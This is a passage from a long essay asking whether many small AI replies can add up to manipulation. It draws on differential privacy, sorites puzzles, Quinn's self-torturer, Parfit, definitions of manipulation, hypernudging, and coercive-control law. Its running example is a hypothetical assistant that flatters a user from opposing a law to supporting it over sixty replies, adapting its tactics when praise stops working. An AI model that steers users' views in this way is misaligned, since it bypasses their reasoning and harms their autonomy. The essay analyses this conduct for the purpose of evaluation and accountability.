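Here ε limits a ratio of probabilities, not a number of points on a scale. With ε = 0.1, one patient's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

If the hospital answers 100 questions in this way, the record can change the probability of the first answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, and that of each later answer, given the earlier ones, by at most the same factor. Multiplying these factors gives at most e^10 for all the answers together. In general, k answers are together kε-differentially private, which is called basic composition. The property "0.1-differentially private" therefore does not compose in the strict sense used so far, because the 100 answers together have an ε of 10. But the hospital knows this total in advance, and *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that designers can treat it as a budget and allocate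 more of it to the answers that need to be most accurate.

An ε of 10 is a weak guarantee, since e^10 is about 22,000. Smith (2025), in *Advanced Composition*, points out that no better bound is possible for this form of the guarantee, but that the total grows much more slowly if we accept a small allowance δ′, roughly a probability that the privacy loss exceeds the stated limit. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) credits the resulting theorem to Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan. For k answers that each satisfy the original guarantee, the new total is

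ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 0.1, k = 100 and δ′ = 0.00001, this is 4.80 + 1.05, or about 5.9 instead of 10. The factor falls from about 22,000 to about 350. The first term grows with the square root of k because some noisy answers happen to point towards the patient's true record and others away from it, so they mostly cancel out, as random steps do. The second term grows in proportion to k and reflects a slight average tilt towards the truth. At these settings, the basic bound is smaller for fewer than 29 answers. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) works out exactly how much privacy can degrade for a given number of answers.

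This works because the guarantee holds no matter what the observer already knows. Each answer has fresh noise, so someone who has read 99 answers still learns no more from the hundredth than its ε allows. In the odd-and-even example, by contrast, both machines counted the same random messages. The guarantee still holds if the observer uses earlier answers to choose each new question. It also holds whatever the observer later does with the answers, which OpenDP's slides call preservation under post-processing.

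### Could a guarantee about influence compose in the same way?

A limit on each exchange can be written so that it also limits the total effect. Suppose that at every exchange, whatever the user's state of mind and the conversation so far, each possible change in that state is at most e^ε times as likely as it would be if the assistant did nothing. These factors multiply, as in basic composition, so after k exchanges any given course of development is at most e^(kε) times as likely as it would be if the assistant had done nothing throughout. With ε = 0.001, a user who had a 10% chance of coming to support the law without the assistant would have at most a 13.5% chance after 300 exchanges. This guarantee limits probabilities instead of distances, so it would avoid one weakness of the 1-point limit, under which drift can grow by itself between exchanges.

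The mathematics is easy, but its assumption is very hard to satisfy. The hospital controls the noise, so it can prove its guarantee from the software, without assuming anything about the people who read the answers. In the guarantee about influence, ε depends on how a person responds to a reply, which the developer does not control.

The guarantee would also have to hold for every state of mind, including those of people who are exhausted, grieving or already close to changing their minds. Taken literally, the condition even rules out ordinary help. Suppose that, without the assistant, a user would never have learned that a train had been cancelled. The probability of that belief under the inactive policy is then zero, so the assistant could not pass on the news, whatever the value of ε. A developer could restrict the guarantee to one attitude, such as support for the law, but a sound argument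 would still count as much toward the limit as flattery that had the same effect.

Another way to make the guarantee compose, based on restrictiveness, is to require that no exchange changes how the user will respond to later ones. But people learn from experience whether to trust an adviser. After relying on an assistant for months, a user may give its 300th reply far more weight than its first, or less if they have caught it in enough mistakes.

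If the user becomes warier, the ceiling calculated from an ε measured at the start still holds. But suppose that ε starts at 0.001 and each exchange makes the user 1% more susceptible to the next. After 300 exchanges, the total is about 1.9 instead of 0.3, and the ceiling on the user's chance of supporting the law rises from 13.5% to about 65%.

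## Where is the line if no single step crosses it?

Even a developer who could measure a user's views exactly would have to decide how much change is too much. In the running example, sixty steps take the user from 30 to 90, and none of them stands out as the one that went too far. Philosophers have discussed such puzzles since the fourth century BC.

### Heaps

One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, then two don't, and if two don't, then three don't. Anyone who keeps going will conclude that a million grains don't make a heap, which is plainly false even though every step looks safe. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap.

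The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) surveys the main replies. According to the epistemic theory, some particular grain turns a non-heap into a heap, but nobody can find out which. Supervaluationists hold that there are many acceptable ways to make "heap" precise. Each one sets a boundary, so it is true that some grain makes the difference. But the boundary falls in different places, so no particular grain can be singled out.

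"Manipulated" is probably a vague word too. If so, both theories imply that a boundary lies somewhere between 30 and 90, but neither helps a tester decide which reply crosses it. The two ends still differ even if no one can see the boundary, just as a million grains are still a heap.

### The self-torturer

Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) turned this into a problem about choice. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000 (unbearable pain), and neighbouring settings feel the same. At every setting, the experimenters offer the person $10,000 to turn the dial up by one. The person can stop at any time but can never turn the dial back down.

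Each turn looks like a good bargain because it brings $10,000 for a change the person can't feel. But at setting 1,000, the person has $10 million and would gladly return it all to be free of the pain.

The person's preferences therefore form a circle. They prefer setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up the dial, but they prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000. This is irrational under standard theories of rational choice, in which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Yet it is hard to say which preference the person should give up, because most people would take $10,000 for a change they could not feel, and most would refuse any sum for a lifetime of agony.

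Quinn wrote of the self-torturer that "most of us are like him in one way or another", as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013). One more bite of food won't make anyone look fatter, but very many bites will, and Quinn suggested that smoking and idleness may work the same way.

### The harmless torturers

The small effects can also come from many different people. In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers. In the "Bad Old Days", each has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button once, which turns the switch once for every one of the thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer has made any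 victim's pain noticeably worse.

An act can be wrong even if its effects on other people are imperceptible. Otherwise, nobody in either story would have done anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. If no turn of the switch made the pain worse, each turn would leave the victim no worse off than the one before, and a thousand turns would leave the victim no worse off than at the start. To avoid this conclusion, we have to accept either that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, or that many turns together can make it worse even if no single turn does. Parfit prefers the first view, since a victim might mind the pain very slightly more without being able to tell, but acts with imperceptible effects can be wrong on either view.

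There are two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. The first is that he causes a lot of pain in total, because he slightly increases the pain of a thousand people. The second is that he belongs to a group that knowingly causes severe pain. To choose between them, Parfit imagines that only one torturer comes to work, on a day when natural causes have already put the victims in as much pain as five hundred turns of the switch would. The torturer presses his button once. He isn't part of a group, so if he acts wrongly, it must be because of the pain he adds himself. Parfit thinks he does act wrongly, because it shouldn't matter whether other people or nature caused the rest of the pain.

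The running example resembles the Bad Old Days because one assistant gives all sixty replies. If sixty different apps each moved the user by 1 point, the case would resemble the later method, and each developer could truthfully say that its app had hardly any effect. On Parfit's view, the developers might still have done something wrong. But any added pain is bad, whereas added support for a law may be good, bad or neither. Parfit's argument therefore shows that small effects count, but it doesn't explain what makes this kind of effect objectionable.

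### Must some step make a difference?

One reply to Quinn is that if a thousand steps together do more harm than $10 million is worth, the average step does more harm than $10,000 is worth, so at least one step must be a bad bargain. This assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harms of the individual steps, which seems doubtful if nobody can feel any single step.

In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong. In their version of the case, as Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the person first tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. The descriptions at setting 0 and setting 1,000 clearly differ, so their frequencies must change somewhere in between. At one setting, the person might call the pain "slight" 96.3% of the time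 and "moderate" 3.7% of the time, and at the next setting 96% and 4%. That is evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average, even if the person can't feel the difference in any one comparison. Someone who cares about pain should take this into account, and at some point the extra $10,000 will no longer be worth the added pain.

This answers the claim that neighbouring settings are exactly alike, though the difference is hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, reliably telling 96.3% from 96% would take about 65,000 descriptions at each setting.

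Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the person may care only about how the pain feels now, not about how they would describe it on other occasions. They also argue that the puzzle doesn't depend on hidden differences. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Every choice to smoke is then identical, so a standard theory seems to allow a person with fixed preferences only to smoke every time or never. Yet someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems rational. A user of an assistant with a rare fault is in a similar position, because no exchange is riskier than the last.

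Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends a stronger claim, that some step must change how the victim feels. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches and asks the victim at each stage, "Are you in pain?" With no switches on, the victim answers "no". If each stage felt the same as the one before, the victim would never change their answer and would still say "no" with all thousand switches on. But by then the victim is in agony and answers "yes", so at least one stage must feel different from the one before it.

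Kagan adds that stages 66 and 67 might seem the same to the victim when compared directly, even though 66 might feel like stage 0 while 67 does not. This is another reason not to judge influence by comparing a user's view only with the one just before it.

He also holds that acts with only a small chance of making a difference can be wrong because of that chance. If a butcher orders another 25 chickens for every 25 sold, a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so each purchase adds an average of one chicken to the butcher's orders. But most purchases change nothing. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates of 25, the same as for 66 buyers. Similarly, once the assistant has moved the user to 90, removing any one of the sixty replies would leave the user at 89 and wouldn't change how they vote. This includes the reply that first took them past 50, since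 the next one would have done so instead.

Nefsky, who calls this the "Problem of Collective Harm", replied to Kagan in 2011 that he dismisses sorites-like cases too quickly. Kagan gives the example of a village that overfishes its lake, and assumes that one fish too many triggers the collapse. Nefsky suggests that there may be no such fish, because there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can replace itself and one that can't. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes how she has also questioned the appeal to small chances. A customer who knew how much spare stock a supply chain holds might be confident of being far from any threshold, and the average effect of a purchase would then be a poor guide to the effect of that one.

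In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) finds that leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of this kind, as Kagan claims. But nothing guarantees that anyone can perceive it, so if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing the threshold may do no harm that matters. He also doubts that comparison with a third state, such as stage 0, will always reveal the difference.

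Kagan may therefore be right that one of the sixty replies makes a special difference, but a tester could not rely on finding it. Even if a tester found the reply after which the user first answered "yes" to "Do you support the law?", that reply might be the most honest of the sixty.

### When no particular step is wrong

Tenenbaum and Raffman offer a solution that doesn't require any single step to be bad. They begin with projects such as writing a book. On a Sunday afternoon, the writer can read one more newspaper article and still finish, and the same is true on every other occasion. But a writer who reads one more article every time will never finish the book. The writer has to put in enough hours, even though no particular hour is necessary.

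Tenenbaum and Raffman call projects such as writing a book over a year vague, and they assess them from two perspectives. Over the whole period, the project requires a person to do enough to finish an acceptable book. At any one moment, it only permits them to write instead of doing something more pleasant. A person who never uses this permission acts irrationally over the year, although no single choice was irrational. They call this "top-down irrationality".

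The self-torturer has two vague projects, to make enough money and to live a life relatively free of pain. Stopping at any of many settings would satisfy both, but going to 1,000 would ruin the second. So the person must stop before it is too late, even though there is no particular setting at which they must stop.

This also explains why the same offer can be good on its own. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, who has back pain and is offered $100,000, just once, to take an injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. They argue that Barry would be foolish to refuse, however much pain he is in. But if one setting on the dial were a bad bargain in itself, as the arithmetical reply implies, he ought to refuse whenever his pain was at that level.

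Critics doubt that this needs a new theory of rationality. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, so a little less pain is always a little better. On that view, Barry's case only seems obvious because we tend to round tiny harms down to zero. In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson objects that vague projects may be just another instance of the sorites paradox. If so, they give no special reason to revise the theory of choice.

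Much of the idea still applies to judging influence despite these objections. In the earlier example, the assistant praises each step towards the law and passes over every doubt. No single omission is a serious fault, since a reply can't mention everything, but the assistant should have mentioned some objections at some point and never did. The developer can be at fault for the pattern even if no particular reply had to be different.

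### Three ways to repair a per-step threshold

A per-step threshold ignores every influence below some size s. Suppose a system keeps the influence of each reply at nine-tenths of s, always in the same direction, and that the influence doesn't fade. The table shows how long the system would take to move a user from 30 to 90 at three exchanges a day.

| Threshold s | Movement per reply | Replies needed | Time needed |
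|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.8 | 34 | 12 days |
| 1 point | 0.9 | 67 | 23 days |
| 0.1 points | 0.09 | 667 | about 7 months |
| 0.01 points | 0.009 | 6,667 | about 6 years |

Lowering the threshold slows the movement but doesn't limit the total. A delay of six years might be protection enough, but nobody could enforce a threshold that low. With the SD of 25 points assumed earlier, a randomised trial that compares only people's final views would need about 9,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, and about 980,000 per group for a 0.1-point effect. A threshold of zero would avoid accumulation, but any reply that taught someone something would cross it.

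A cumulative threshold limits the total shift instead. With a limit of 10 points, the assistant could move the user from 30 to 40, and the rule would block the next push. Both the limit and the choice of which reply to block are arbitrary. The eleventh reply may be no different in kind from the first, or may contain the best argument of all, and the rule would have blocked a different reply if they had come in another order. The developer must also decide when to restart the count. If it restarts every month, the user can move 10 points a month and reach 90 in six months, so the cumulative limit becomes a per-step threshold with larger steps. If it never restarts, the rule permanently blocks further pushes to a user who used up the 10 points years ago, even if they changed their mind for good reasons.

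Another solution is to choose a stopping point in advance. The philosopher Michael Bratman recommends this for the self-torturer, who might decide at the start to stop at setting 25. At 25, the person will want to go one step further, but someone who gives up the plan then can expect to give up any later plan too, and to reach 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this too strict. If the person stops at 26 instead, with more money and no noticeable extra pain, it is hard to see what was irrational about it. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) compares solutions based on plans with Tenenbaum and Raffman's approach and finds both incomplete.

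Before asking an assistant about a law, a user could decide to stop after twenty exchanges and read the law's critics. Twenty is as arbitrary as setting 25 in Quinn's puzzle, but the user has a stronger reason to keep to the plan than the self-torturer does. The self-torturer has the same preferences at 25 as at 0 and so is well placed to reconsider, whereas after twenty exchanges the user would be reconsidering with views that the assistant has helped to form. The disadvantage is that the user chooses the stopping point when they know least about the law, so it may come just as they begin to understand it.

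The remaining repair is to judge the whole plan. Portmore argues in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that turning the dial may not always be what a person ought to do, even if it is always the best option by their own preferences. A reviewer could likewise accept that each reply was the most helpful one available and still object to all sixty together. Reading the replies as a set would show whether the assistant gave reasons or only encouragement, which a count of points can't show.

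But the reviewer has to decide what counts as the whole. It might be one evening's conversation, everything the assistant ever said about the law, or a year of exchanges on all subjects. A record that looks one-sided over an evening may look balanced over a year. Reviewers will also disagree about how much one-sidedness is too much. And if they object, the developer will know that enough replies must change to fix the problem, but not which ones.

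All these rules set the line at a partly arbitrary point, as speed limits do. A line can still be worth having, because a limit of 50 km/h may be hard to justify over one of 51 but easy to justify over one of 150.

### Does agreeing to every step mean agreeing to the result?

The self-torturer agrees to every turn of the dial, but would have chosen 0 if the experimenters had offered a single choice at the start between 0 and 1,000. Agreeing to each step in a series like this therefore doesn't amount to agreeing to the end result.

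We may still hold the self-torturer partly responsible, because he knew from the start that more offers would come. Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast him with an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets each earlier turn, thinks his pain comes from an accident and has no reason to expect another offer. The amnesiac seems rational at every step, even when he ends up in agony. Each time, he agrees to what he thinks is a single small change, so it would be wrong to treat him as having accepted a thousand.

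A user of an assistant is between the two. They know they have used it before and will probably use it again, but they may not remember what they thought of the law two months ago or know that the replies all push the same way. They have also agreed to less than the self-torturer, who knows that each turn raises the current. The user has asked for an answer and may not realise that it will move their views.

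A user's consent to the steps would count for more if they knew where the steps tend to lead. A developer might have found that most people who start at 30 and discuss the law with its assistant end up near 90. A user who knew this and carried on would have accepted the risk of that result, as an informed smoker does. Consent would also count for more if the user could easily go back, which the self-torturer can't. But that option only helps a user who still wants to go back, and someone who has reached 90 may see no reason to.

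### When the user is happy with the result

The comparison with the self-torturer fails here. At 1,000, the self-torturer wants to undo everything, and this regret is the clearest sign that something went wrong. But the user at 90 supports the law and may be glad to have changed their mind. Similarly, in an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system turns a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he welcomes what he would once have rejected.

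The strength of the endorsement as evidence depends on what else the same process could have produced. Suppose constant praise would lead 90% of users to support a law whether or not it was good. A user's support would then be no evidence that the law is good, however sincere and confident the user was. Now suppose a fair discussion leads 80% of users to support a law if it is good, but only 20% if it is bad. Someone who initially thought the law was equally likely to be good or bad should, after learning that one of these users supports it, think there is an 80% chance that it is good.

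Endorsement can still have value when small steps led to it. A person may come to love jazz after a friend plays them slightly more difficult records every week for a year. They would not have chosen those records at the start, and the steps produced their enjoyment, but few people would say that it doesn't count. With tastes, there may be nothing to be right or wrong about except what the person enjoys. The earlier self also has no special authority, since the user's opposition at 30 had causes too, some of which may have been no better than flattery.

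A more demanding test is whether the user would still endorse their new view if they knew how it came about. Parfit describes a theory of rational aims that gives weight to the aims a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly, rather than the aims they have now. To apply this idea to the assistant, we would show the user their original view, the objections the assistant left out and the praise it gave at each step. If the user then went back to 40, their earlier contentment at 90 would count for little. It would count for more if they stayed at 90, but it would not be conclusive, because an assistant that can change what people think of a law may also be able to change which ways of being convinced they consider fair.

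## Does manipulation lie in single acts or in the system that produces them?

If a user complains that the assistant manipulated them into supporting the law, the developer can ask which of the sixty replies did it. If manipulation always consists of particular acts, this is a fair question, and a user who can't answer it has no case. But some philosophers and legal scholars think the process that chose the replies can be manipulative even if no single reply looks wrong.

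### Manipulation as something a person does

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago drops hints until Othello believes his wife has been unfaithful. This kind of manipulation has an agent, an intention and a target. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation similarly, as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware by trying.

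Each act can still be innocuous on its own. Iago could deny that any one hint meant much, but they were all part of his plan. Similarly, if a developer secretly wanted users to support the law and built the assistant to find out who craves approval, sixty pieces of mild praise could be parts of one manipulation.

Susser and colleagues also discuss advertisements for doctors. A banner with a doctor's contact details, shown to visitors to a health website, is unlikely to manipulate anyone. But by their account, it would be wrong for a psychiatrist to advertise only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. An inspector who saw that advertisement once might find only a name and a phone number. The objection is to the rule that decides who sees it and when, which a single showing doesn't reveal.

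The definition still requires somebody to intend the influence. If training led the assistant to flatter its users and nobody at the company planned this, then by this definition nobody manipulated them, no matter how much their views changed.

### Hypernudging

A nudge presents a choice in a way that predictably changes what people choose, without forbidding any option or changing the costs much. For example, a cafeteria that puts the salad in front of the lasagne is nudging its customers. In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2017) introduced that word for nudging by software that keeps rearranging the choices for each person.

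The software tracks what a person does, adds this to a profile, uses the profile to rearrange what the person sees next, and then repeats the process with the person's response. Yeung's example is Google Maps, which tells a driver to turn left and, if the driver turns right, works out a new route. This information also goes to the company, which can store it and use it for other purposes. The software also adjusts the choices it offers each person based on trends among all its users, so what one person ignores may later change what another sees.

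Yeung compares software that continuously adjusts its suggestions with a speed hump, which she treats as a fixed nudge. A driver can ignore Google Maps just as they can take the hump at speed, so no single instruction has much power. But the hump can't respond to what the driver does, and it slows an ambulance as much as any other vehicle. The software can tailor its suggestions to each person and replace any that fail, and it can do so for millions of people at once, while a hump affects one or two vehicles at a time. Yeung therefore attributes the software's power to the continuous adjustment rather than to any particular arrangement of choices.

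This makes inspection difficult. Yeung reports that the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300, and that the company typically changed its ranking algorithm two or three times a week. Even if an inspector approved one day's feed, the approval would be weak evidence about the next month's.

In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, Mills (2022) argues that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that change over time in response to feedback, rather than a type of nudge. Personalising nudges isn't enough to make them a hypernudge. In one programme, American high-school students received text messages reminding them to start, continue or complete an application for student aid, depending on how far they had got. These messages were personalised, but a short script sent them at fixed intervals, and Mills doesn't count them as a hypernudge.

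According to Mills, the main difference between nudges and hypernudges is that hypernudges continue after people refuse them. Someone who declines to become an organ donor has finished with that nudge, but someone who ignores a recommended video immediately gets another recommendation. This continues until they accept one or leave the service, which may also mean losing touch with friends. Although each refusal is easy, a hundred of them are tiring. Mills calls the difficulty of continually refusing the "burden of avoidance".

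Yeung raises a similar problem with consent. People agree to share their data one transaction at a time, but many harms to privacy are cumulative, so people can't easily judge the risk of any one agreement. A warning wouldn't necessarily weaken the influence either. Mills points to several experiments in which nudges still worked when people knew about them, although Yeung cites the view that nudges "work best in the dark".

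The loop explains why hypernudging is powerful but not when it is wrong. Google Maps uses it to take drivers where they have chosen to go, and most are grateful. Yeung objects to companies that use it to steer people towards the companies' own goals, by means that users can't see or properly agree to.

Chatbots can run the same loop in conversation. Cardiff University's *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* (2024) describes efforts to combine generative AI with user data and the kind of optimisation that recommender systems use. A feed selects from existing posts, but a chatbot can write a sentence for one person and reword it if it has no effect. In a 2026 example from Li and colleagues, an assistant endorses someone's distrust of other people in terms that fit better each time, which would be a hypernudge of this kind. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, published the same year, were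 too short to show how much a chatbot could gain from months of learning what works on one person.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk rejects the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks the advertisers are manipulating her, even though neither their method nor their motive is secret.

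He defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows the person any reasons to do so. The manipulator must intend to influence someone, but need not intend to deceive or exploit anyone.

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) now calls this "indifference", because skilled manipulators often take great care over their methods. He also replaces the manipulator's intention with the function of the influence, so the account covers software. A video recommender can have the function of keeping people watching, whether or not any engineer thought of it that way. If it chooses videos only by how well they keep people watching, it is indifferent to whether they give people any reason to watch.

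The philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson reach a similar view in their work on "manipulative machines". Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) summarises it with an imaginary engineer at Instagram, who builds an algorithm to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest people. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows American users videos calling for insurrection, along with gun advertisements. Some viewers are sympathetic and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching. The engineer expected none of this, so it seems wrong to say the engineer is manipulating them.

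A definition of manipulation as any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, whether or not anyone intends it, covers too much. Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed his judgement but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and co-authors therefore also require that the behaviour exist partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The stranger's face looks the way it does for reasons unrelated to its effect on Daniel, whereas the algorithm shows the videos partly because they hold people's attention in a way that bypasses their judgement.

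The table applies these definitions to four explanations of how the user in the running example moved from 30 to 90. "Yes" means the user's treatment counts as manipulation.

| What happened | Susser and colleagues | Klenk | Pepp and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer secretly built the assistant to win support through flattery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer did the same but made sure users understood it | No | Yes | Yes |
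| Training favoured flattery because it kept people talking, and nobody planned this | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training favoured sound arguments, but only because they kept people talking | No | Yes | No |

The third row needs qualifying if training rewarded only the time users spent talking, because the change in their views may have been a by-product. On the accounts based on function, the assistant would then have manipulated users into talking longer, but not necessarily into supporting the law.

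Klenk accepts the surprising answer in the last row. He thinks a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she expects them to win votes is still manipulating them. On his account, reading a reply can't rule out manipulation, however good its reasons are, because the verdict depends on why the assistant gave it. Yet his original definition doesn't count some one-sided influence as manipulation, because its only test is whether the manipulator cares about revealing reasons for the desired result. An assistant that sincerely tried to show the user every good reason to support the law, and never mentioned a reason to oppose it, would pass that test all sixty times.

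Testers can investigate why an assistant gives the replies it does by changing how a simulated user reacts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system adapts in ways that maintain or increase its influence on someone, its behaviour seems to result from planning. Suppose praise stops working on the user, and the assistant switches to guilt and then to false urgency, each time in favour of the law. This would be evidence that it chooses its replies for their effect, though testers would still have to rule out other explanations, such as the assistant copying the user's change of tone.

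### Wrongs that consist of a pattern

Courts already judge some conduct between people as a pattern. The Serious Crime Act made controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or family member a crime in England and Wales from December 2015. Asking a partner where they are, looking at a receipt or suggesting that they skip a visit to a friend is usually harmless. But a person who demands to know their partner's location every hour, checks everything they spend and gradually cuts them off from their friends may be committing the offence.

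Prosecutors have to prove that the behaviour was repeated or continuous and had a serious effect on the victim. A serious effect means that the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted their daily life. Messages, bank records and friends' testimony can show how the acts fitted together and how the victim's life changed. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused intended that effect. It is enough that a reasonable person with the same information would have known about it.

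American law on hostile work environments also looks at the whole course of conduct. In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider all the circumstances, including how often the conduct occurred, how severe it was and whether it interfered with the employee's work. Both the employee and a reasonable person must find the environment hostile or abusive. In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), the Court said that this kind of violation doesn't happen on any particular day, and that a single act may not be enough to sue over.

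Several colleagues can create a hostile environment together even if each makes only a few remarks. The employer may then be liable if it knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to stop it. An employer can't defend itself simply by showing that no single remark was serious enough.

Someone investigating an assistant could look for similar evidence. The chat logs would show the repeated conduct, people who know the user might describe its effects, and the company's data might show whether the company should have noticed. The comparison gives us a reason to judge the replies together. But fear and an abusive workplace are clearly bad, whereas supporting a law isn't, so the comparison doesn't give us a standard for deciding when the replies' combined effect is wrong.

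The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act proposed banning systems that cause harm through subliminal techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2023) objected that adaptive systems can discover weaknesses in people who belong to no vulnerable group. The final law, whose bans have applied since February 2025, also covers purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. It bans them if they materially distort behaviour, even when that is not the objective, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The preamble also refers to harms that accumulate over time.

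### Does this leave nobody to blame?

People can be responsible for an algorithm's manipulation even if nobody intended it, because what manipulated someone is a separate question from who should have prevented it. Pepp and co-authors call the algorithm the manipulator but place the duty to take precautions on the companies that release it. Carroll and colleagues also say that describing a system as having intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility. Similarly, the law on hostile workplaces can hold an employer liable for harassment it should have stopped.

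In some cases, a company may have taken every reasonable precaution and its assistant may still have learned to manipulate people in a way nobody could have foreseen. Blaming the company for the early harm would be unfair. But it would have to act once it learned of the problem, and it might reasonably owe the users compensation even without being at fault.

### Would every good teacher count as a manipulator?

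A tutor watches a pupil attempt a problem, judges what the pupil has misunderstood, chooses the next exercise accordingly and watches again. Hypernudging follows the same loop, and so does a shopkeeper who remembers what customers like and suggests something new. If adapting to people were enough for manipulation, much of ordinary life would count as manipulation.

But none of the definitions above makes adaptation sufficient for manipulation, and they differ over what else is needed. A stop-smoking app, for example, may use peer pressure and emotional appeals, timed for when a user is most likely to give in. Cohen does not consider this manipulative, because the user wants to quit and knows the app is trying to influence them. On Klenk's account, it could be manipulative if the app is indifferent to whether its messages reveal any reasons.

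Klenk's definition covers many harmless cases. He accepts that parents often manipulate young children, who may not yet understand the reasons for what they have to do, and he suspects that this is often permissible. On his view, calling an influence manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. This makes the definition consistent, but less useful to a regulator who wants to know what to prohibit. Klenk himself says that a key remaining challenge is to avoid classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

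A better test for tutors is what makes them adjust their teaching. A good tutor changes course when the pupil misunderstands something, and is pleased when the pupil finds a sound objection or no longer needs lessons. An app built to increase the time pupils spend on it might instead make the exercises slightly too easy or withhold the explanation that would let the pupil finish. The two might set the same exercises for a week. The difference would appear when what helped the pupil understand the subject was no longer what kept the pupil on the app.

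### Is "the system" only another name for its acts?

The assistant influences the user only through its sixty replies, but a list of them leaves out what it would have done if the user had reacted differently. A sceptic who says that the system is nothing more than its replies overlooks this. The good tutor and the app that rewards time spent can set the same exercises for a week and still differ in how they would have responded to other reactions. We need to know about those responses to judge why an assistant chose the replies it gave.

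The sceptic might instead say the wrong lies in one act, the developer's decision to release the assistant. This works if the developer released it to manipulate people, or carelessly skipped the tests. But suppose two companies release similar assistants with equal care, and only one assistant later learns to flatter its users into staying. The two decisions were equally good, so they can't explain why only one company's users were manipulated.

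After releasing an assistant, a company also usually keeps retraining the model, changing its instructions and collecting data on how people respond. If the company learns from the data that users who receive constant praise find it harder and harder to stop using the assistant, it is at fault for letting the pattern continue, even though it may not have known about it at release.

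## Do small requests make people more likely to accept larger ones?

People become more willing to grant a large request after they have granted a small one. Psychologists have studied this pattern, called the foot-in-the-door effect, since the 1960s. Testers usually check a message's effect on people who haven't responded to earlier messages, so their results apply to a long sequence only if people's earlier actions don't change how they respond.

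### Soap and lawn signs

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments in 1966. In the first, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, on behalf of a consumer group. The caller asked whether five or six men could come to the woman's home for two hours and go through her cupboards to list every household product. Of 36 women who received only this request, 22% agreed. Another 36 had answered eight questions about their household soaps three days earlier, and 53% of them agreed.

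In one of two other groups of 36, the women agreed to answer the soap questions but the caller never asked them, and 33% accepted the visit. In the other, the caller only introduced himself and described his organization, and 28% accepted. Earlier contact with the caller therefore seems to explain little of the rise.

In the second experiment, the researchers went door to door, asking some people to display a three-inch sign and others to sign a petition. Each sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different researcher, who didn't know what anyone had agreed to, asked for permission to put a large "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. A photograph showed the badly lettered sign hiding much of a house.

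| Earlier request | People | Agreed to the lawn sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 17% |
| Small sign about safe driving | 25 | 76% |
| Petition about safe driving | 23 | 48% |
| Small sign about California's beauty | 21 | 48% |
| Petition about California's beauty | 19 | 47% |

The most surprising result is in the last row. These people had signed one stranger's petition about scenery, which would have looked harmless to anyone who examined it. Two weeks later, they were almost three times as likely as the first group to let another stranger put up a sign about driving.

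### How large is the effect?

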